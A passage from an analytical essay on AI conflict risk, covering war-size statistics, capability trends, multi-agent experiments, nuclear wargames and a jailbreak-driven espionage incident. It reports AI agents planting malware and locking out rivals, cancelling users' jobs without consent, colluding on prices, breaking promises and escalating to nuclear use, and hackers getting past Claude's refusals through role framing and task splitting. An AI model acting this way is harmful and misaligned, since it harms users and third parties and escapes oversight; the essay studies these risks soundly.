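Deaths from natural disasters, which involve no competition, follow a similar pattern to deaths from wars. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found exponents between 1.54 and 1.64 for deaths in three sets of conflicts, 1.51 for earthquakes and wildfires, and 1.65 for storms. The wide spread of war sizes is therefore not evidence that a balance of power limits the damage.

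### Whether the pattern has survived earlier technologies

The best reason to apply these statistics to AI is that the pattern seems to have lasted through enormous changes in population, communications and weapons. Clauset calls this persistence "a profound mystery".

The main test in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) concerns the decades after the Second World War. A war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every six years from 1823 to 1939, but about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether this could be luck, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars but drew their sizes at random from the whole record. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful. He estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. In his model, the chance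 of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

Other researchers have found signs of change. When they counted deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, included civil wars and started the peaceful period in 1950, they could reject many versions of the claim that nothing had changed. Clauset objects to dividing by population, because doubling the population of Canada would not make a war in Yemen twice as deadly. Braumoeller also argued that the distribution of war sizes has stayed the same since 1816, but a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) calls his case "weak and confused".

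Industrial and nuclear weapons did not obviously change the distribution of war sizes. But the data contain too few large wars to reveal anything short of a dramatic change, so they cannot establish that AI would leave the distribution unchanged.

### From wars between states to wars with AI

The analyst who estimated one in 16 trillion thinks deaths in past wars are a strong reason to doubt that a war fought with AI would kill everyone, and that only extraordinary evidence should overcome that doubt. A reader asked whether deaths from cars and factory machines would also prove that AI cannot cause extinction. The analyst replied that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car accidents are to advanced AI, and that the arrival of a new species would be a closer comparison for AI replacing humans.

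The researcher and co-author who studied the tail draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because they regard military AI as one reason why old limits on war may no longer hold. Both sides are discussing wars that people fight with AI. Nobody in this debate uses the statistics to predict conflicts among AI systems pursuing their own goals, so applying them to such conflicts is purely an inference. It holds only if the forces that make wars grow or stop remain roughly the same, and they might not for several reasons.

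AI could change how often wars escalate. With an α of 1.6, a war of any size has about a one in four chance of growing tenfold. If automated command systems left leaders less time to stop, and that chance rose to one in two, the chance of a war reaching 8 billion deaths would rise from 0.007% to 0.8%. If AI instead helped enemies judge each other's strength and settle early, and the chance of tenfold growth fell to one in eight, the chance of 8 billion deaths would fall to about 0.00006%. Crisis simulations played by AI models give some early evidence about which direction is more likely.

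Replacing soldiers with machines could weaken one of the proposed limits on the size of wars. If public opposition grows because more families lose someone, a government with robot armies could fight for longer before it faced much opposition at home. Wars might also kill fewer people, at least until one side began to attack cities.

New weapons could change the shape of the curve. A conventional war grows only while people keep supplying troops and ammunition, but an engineered virus can keep spreading without any further human decisions. Suppose one war in 1,000 led to the release of a virus that killed everyone. Extinction would then be about 14 times as likely as the power law with an α of 1.6 implies, and the curve would have the second peak that the all-or-nothing view predicts. Even if this had been true since 1816, there would be a 64% chance that none of González-Val's 447 wars would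 have led to such a release. The historical record therefore cannot rule out a second peak, and for most of that period nobody had weapons that could cause one.

Shared AI models would make wars less independent. Clauset's simulations draw the size of each war independently. If many armed forces relied on the same model to interpret warnings, one flaw could make several crises escalate in the same week, and those crises might merge into a single war.

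The number and type of combatants matter too. Few states can fight a large war today, but AI might allow many smaller groups to do serious damage, in attacks that might resemble terrorism more than war. González-Val notes that studies of terrorist attacks have found exponents of about 2.5, which means that attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 32 times rarer. For an attack that had already killed 1,000 people, the chance of it killing 8 billion would be about one in 23 billion, compared with one in 14,000 for a war with an α of 1.6. But terrorists have rarely had weapons that spread by themselves, so that exponent could change as well. If conquest or economic competition instead left only two AI powers, wars might be rare but nearly always large.

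A war between AI systems might also decide who controls the world without killing many people, for example if one side disabled the other's data centres and took over its factories in a day. Such a war would count as very small if measured by deaths.

If the power law did carry over, it would support the continuum view but still give people good reason to fear the largest wars. With an α of 1.6 and 52 wars in a century, there would be a 55% chance that the deadliest war kills between one million and one billion people, and a 0.4% chance that some war kills everyone. But because wars ten times as deadly would be only four times rarer, the 0.1% of wars that kill more than 100 million people would account for about 90% of all expected deaths.

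## Measurements of AI progress and of the gaps between developers

The continuum view's first two premises are that AI progress is gradual and that many AI systems are comparable. By late 2026, researchers could test the first against several years of measurements of how fast AI models improve. They had patchier evidence on the second, which depends on how closely developers follow one another. Most of the measurements support gradual progress, but progress has been speeding up, and so far it has changed AI research much more than the economy.

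### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed.
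2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours.
4. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 24-hour one. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

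The horizons in the table come from the newsletter Understanding AI. The last column is a rough calculation from each pair of neighbouring rows.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
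| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt used the full set of models to calculate doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Several companies had by then completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and he noted that none of them had produced a very large jump.

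Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR had few tasks that long, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

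Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount may also not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 and o1 are at opposite ends of the 2-to-30-minute range, so progress between them was probably slower than the table suggests, and the acceleration since then was probably sharper.

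### A jump and a bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. As the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it uses item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a standard version of the theory, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

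1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because every model and test is on the same scale, researchers can compare models that took different tests.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress follows a steady line. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, two separate lines did better than a single straight line. One line was for ordinary models and the other was for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

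The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to write working code. Developers have not made performance under these conditions a priority in training. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. A computer can also often check whether a cyberattack worked, but not whether a model has succeeded at work that requires months of laboratory experiments. Epoch AI's results are therefore a better reason to expect rapid gains in cyberattacks than in biological weapons.

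METR has also tried to measure work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers these newer tests. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

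### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence of recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

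METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

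Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates from ratings by its own models that AI led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. So a twofold change in the pace of progress accompanied a more than 25-fold increase in the share of research led by AI. Something like this would happen if many research tasks needed roughly the same level of ability and Claude passed that level in a few months. The increase is a peaceful example of the threshold objection, in which steady growth in ability suddenly makes a great deal possible.

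Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Counting chips is therefore a poor way for a rival or a government to track a company's progress.

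Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, when developers reward it for successful work. An increase in this second-stage training was one of the changes behind the jump that Epoch AI found. Loss could therefore keep falling smoothly even while what models can do improves suddenly.

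The writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that tests like METR's reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on these tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating from the tests gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. By his figures, the horizon on real research tasks was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make these horizons too short, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. A large but constant gap between tests and real work would also leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, but four months is a short time to judge a trend.

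### Little effect on the economy so far

The world economy has shown no sign of the four years of very rapid growth that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on them reached 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but most of the extra money went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, he estimates that GDP is about 0.6% higher.

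These figures measure the effect of building AI, and economists would expect a larger effect from using it. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), also finds small effects on productivity. Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and most of the recent rise in productivity growth seems to have begun before generative AI spread.

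*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay on Benjamin Todd's blog, calculates that the leading AI developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The earlier discussion of Christiano's test used a simple model in which human output stays constant. That model shows what would happen if AI's total economic output kept growing at each of these rates.

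| Period | Yearly growth factor | Growth of total output in the four years before the first one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 | 82% |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 37% |
| Early 2026 | 8 | 17% |

Doubling in four years would require 100% growth over that period, so each year's growth rate fails the test by more than the last. The real economy would change less abruptly than the one in the model, and revenue is only a rough guide to output. But faster growth from a tiny base makes it more likely that AI will transform the economy without several years of obvious warning.

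So far, AI has changed AI research before changing the wider economy, as Yudkowsky's side of the debate would predict. This isn't strong evidence for an abrupt takeoff, because AI companies know the technology best and can adopt it without asking a regulator, so they would probably be first in a slow takeoff too. The lag does weaken Christiano's expectation that slightly worse systems will transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. A hospital that hardly uses AI is safe from most AI failures but also learns little about handling them.

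### How far apart the developers are

A handful of American companies build most of the leading models, and their ranking changes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon as measured by METR was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was two months older. At one doubling every four months, two months of progress would explain an increase of only 40%, so Anthropic's model was about two months ahead of the trend. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 included GPT-5.2's estimated horizon of about six hours, so METR's data don't establish whether either company was ahead.

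Companies' rankings by revenue can also change quickly. Todd calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company could start with a third of its rival's revenue and roughly catch up within a year.

Anthropic might also be pulling ahead of other developers. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 times the old pace to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR also offers less dramatic explanations, such as that the earlier figures understated how good Anthropic's models were. If Anthropic were progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, a rival still at the old pace would fall behind by almost 11 months of old-pace progress every year.

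The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. In late 2025 it had estimated that open models, including American ones, lagged by about three months on average. Both figures are averages over several years, so they may not describe the gaps at the end of 2026.

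A developer can make up for a lag in algorithms by using more computing power. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with seven-month-old algorithms needs about 1.9 times as much computing power to train an equally good model. Chinese developers may not be able to get that much, but a rich American company usually can.

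Open models spread power only if people use them. In March 2026, fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models, according to polling that Carollo and colleagues cite, although open models' share was rising quickly on platforms popular with heavy users. However, criminals may use open models even if most consumers don't, and one capable group with a private copy would be enough to cause a disaster.

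### Models that the public has not seen

The strongest models at any moment have usually not been released yet. Commenting on METR's assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single step up at Claude Mythos. When he includes the internal models, he sees that step as part of a general acceleration.

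The public version may matter more for society, though. Suppose a company progresses at 1.9 times the old pace and keeps its best models private for four months. When it releases one, everyone else gets nearly eight months of progress at the old pace all at once. The argument for smaller disasters assumes that companies deploy each slightly better system as soon as it is profitable. If they hold models back, even for good reasons such as safety, hospitals and banks experience AI progress in larger steps than the developers do.

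OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that leading developers adopt common limits based on measures such as pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This could narrow the gaps between them, because slower developers would have time to reach a limit while the leaders waited there. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that a limit based on loss alone would be incomplete.

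### How often other technologies have jumped

A 2020 study by AI Impacts gives a base rate for sudden technological progress. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in nearly 40 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It found ten events that each brought more progress than another century at the previous rate would have, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

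That is a high threshold, and AI has not come close to it on METR's measure. The rise from five hours to 12 in early 2026 took two and a half months, when at the usual rate it would have taken about five. The researchers also looked for trends in which they suspected a jump, so their results probably exaggerate how common such jumps are.

The trends in the study each had, on average, about one of these enormous jumps per thousand years. Someone watching a single measure of AI would therefore have little reason to expect one. But if 100 separate abilities could be dangerous, and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of such a jump every year, the chance of at least one jump within ten years would be 63%.

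### What an average can hide

An index that combines many tests would barely change if a model's score jumped on one of them. If an index is the simple average of 100 scores, and a model goes from 0% to 100% on a test of designing viruses while its other scores stay the same, the index rises by one percentage point.

A model's success rate on a single task can jump even when its underlying ability improves gradually. In the formula behind the capability index, *a* sets how steeply the success rate on a question rises with capability. If *a* is 4, a model one unit below the question's difficulty answers correctly 2% of the time, and a model one unit above it 98% of the time. If *a* is 1, the same improvement raises the rate only from 27% to 73%. The threshold objection amounts to the claim that taking over the world is a task with a high *a*. Nobody can estimate *a* for a task that no model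 has completed, so data on easier tasks cannot settle whether that claim is true.

Developers with equal test scores can also have unequal power. Two companies whose models tie on every test could differ tenfold in the number of copies they can run. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A developer with a slightly weaker model may have the support of an army or a chip industry, while the developer of the best model may depend on a government that can shut it down. If two rivals have equal scores because they train their models in the same way, there will appear to be a balance of power even if both sets of models would fail at the same time.

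## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can put several AI systems into the same simulated hospital, market or war to see whether they restrain one another, which test scores can't show. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with opposed aims harm one another; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people need them to compete. Rival AI systems would protect people from a dangerous one only if they could act together to stop it, without joining it or starting a ruinous war.

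The experiments are far simpler than the situations they represent. They last hours or a few dozen turns, the patients and countries are imaginary, and most studies cover only a few model families. Agents keep no money or territory after a run ends, so the experiments can't show whether one system would gradually dominate the others.

### Teams that check less than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving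 money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

Each team had a project manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how teams would behave on another task.

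The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

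Nine agents can be less likely to test a program than one agent working alone. As an invented example, suppose a lone agent has an 80% chance of testing the program, but each member of a team of nine has only a 10% chance because it expects the others to do it. The chance that at least one of the nine tests it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a document that set out the safety requirements with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. These results raise concerns about Drexler's proposal to have AI systems find flaws in each other's work, but they don't fully test it, because the reviewers were copies of the model they reviewed, while Drexler wanted critics with different knowledge and a reason to find faults.

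### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents that work for different people have a harder problem because they aren't given a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios in which several users wanted the same limited resource. In some runs each user had a separate agent, and in others a single coordinator served everyone.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved.

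| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of 16. Quadrupling the group therefore reduced the average number of active agents from 2.6 to 1.6. Agents from OpenAI and Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Groups in which this happened usually got more valuable work done.

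Other failures came from bad timing. In scenarios where personal assistants arranged a shared food order or hotel booking, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had read it before paying only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

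Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, three simple instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But somebody had to give every agent the same instructions, which may be impossible when the agents belong to strangers.

Most of these failures are small and easy to reverse, like those at the lower end of the continuum. Using a single coordinator is the simplest fix, but it could make the rare failures larger. One serious mistake by the coordinator could harm all its users at once, much like a correlated failure among separate agents.

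### Making the same mistakes

Copies of one model often make the same choice at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game together, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue tried to get ahead by sending requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would probably have done little damage, but many similar agents doing it at once jammed the queue for everyone.

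Small differences between agents can help a group complete more work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 with Sol, an OpenAI model, and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Google's Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol's groups averaged 5.1 jobs. The numbers made no difference with Haiku, an Anthropic model whose agents made the same choice every time.

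Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will affect many systems at once.

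Shared mistakes limit what people gain by consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 models each had a 75% chance of being right and erred independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time, and all 15 would be wrong on about one question in a billion.

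Two models can share mistakes about Colombian law and still have different goals, so these results support Hubinger's argument about shared misalignment only indirectly. They are better evidence that AI systems from different companies are not independent safeguards.

### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Economists worry that pricing software could keep prices above the competitive level even if nobody designed it to collude, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls "autonomous algorithmic collusion". Anthropic tested for this with groups of three to eight agents that sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. When the agents could send private messages, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they used a public listings board to match one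 another's prices to the penny.

A textbook model explains how high prices can last without an agreement. Suppose *n* sellers equally share a profit of 1 per round as long as all of them keep the price high. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Each seller values every round δ times as much as the round before. Keeping the price high is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ), so a seller does better not to undercut if

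(1/*n*)/(1 − δ) > 1, which means δ > 1 − 1/*n*.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a pricing model to argue that differences in patience undermine collusion, so buyers are safer when the agents differ. In the simple model, δ measures how much a seller values future profits. Two sellers can keep prices high only if each has a δ above 0.5, so one with a δ of 0.4 will undercut a partner whose δ is 0.9. The least patient seller therefore decides the outcome. The threshold rises to 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight.

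Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI-run firms did this for several goods without communicating directly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, because illegal collusion requires an agreement. It also cites evidence that pricing software raised fuel stations' profit margins only in markets with more than one station. Better price-setting alone should have helped lone stations too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation.

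Higher fuel prices are a mild harm, but they suggest that AI systems don't need secret messages to cooperate against people. Cooperating in a takeover would be harder, because the systems would risk far more and could not check each other's behaviour on a public board. AI systems also break promises when they gain from it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models played a board game in which players negotiate before they move, and the models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or launch an attack.

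### A fight over one program

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The agents soon assumed their rivals were sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malware disguised as another agent's work.

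The outcome of these fights depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours per run. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their malware and asked a human to decide.

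The newest models did not always avoid force. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out its rivals, then gave back control and agreed to a truce. This is a good outcome in software, where an agent can restore a rival's account. Making peace after striking first would be much less reassuring in a conflict where the first move destroyed a city.

A group of agents can also destroy itself. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of ten agents, run by the company Emergence AI on the model Grok, that became extremely violent and lost all ten agents within four days. Emergence AI ran only one simulation per model, so the result could have been bad luck.

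### Simulated nuclear crises

Governments are exploring AI as an adviser in military decisions, so researchers have had models play national leaders. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents govern fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, all eight ran on the same model and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

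*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no model reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. A pattern of many mild actions and a few extreme ones loosely resembles the record of past wars.

Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-sided crisis games. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games.

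Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Payne's percentages give the following numbers for the highest level each player reached.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Limited nuclear use | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

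Most players therefore stopped at a dangerous level short of the worst one. This result is closer to the continuum view than to the all-or-nothing view, but the levels do not measure deaths. A limited nuclear strike, for example, could kill a few soldiers or much of a city's population.

The limits also failed by accident. In Payne's games, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a larger but still limited nuclear campaign in the other.

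Once a crisis had begun, the models rarely backed down. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. It became more willing to fight when waiting meant losing, like a declining power in Fearon's model.

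*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that studies of AI wargames often find a strong tendency to escalate, with large differences between models. Payne's games had only two sides, however, so they may miss some of the dangers of a multipolar world.

Models seem much more cautious when they answer one question at a time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a country should do in 76 escalation scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and threatening to use them in 8–22%. But when the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts.

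Even a small chance of nuclear use at each choice adds up over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 48% of games would include it. Repetition alone can't explain why 95% of Payne's games included nuclear use. The rest must come from other differences, such as the models, the deadlines or the opponent's behaviour.

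The players' goals may matter most. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries and let the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when one side got extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the importance of goals is more a hypothesis than a finding. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that wargames can expose an AI system's failures but cannot establish that it is safe. Governments are also unlikely to let their AI advisers choose their own goals. Rivera and colleagues, who gave models goals in their own simulations, expect military and diplomatic users to do the same.

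## Incidents so far and how governments and companies responded

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several real organisations. These incidents help test the continuum view's predictions that limited harms come before large ones and that people respond to the limited harms by correcting what went wrong. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the AI companies involved, which have reasons to make themselves look good.

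### Spies who used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models and spent ten days investigating. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, it blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split their attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

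The group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded with a few. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret, which hindered the hackers. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the targets, informed the authorities and improved its detection methods.

The case partly supports Barak's advice to rely more on detection than on refusal. Anthropic's monitoring caught the hackers after they had got past Claude's refusals, but some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic stopped them.

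### The break-in at Hugging Face

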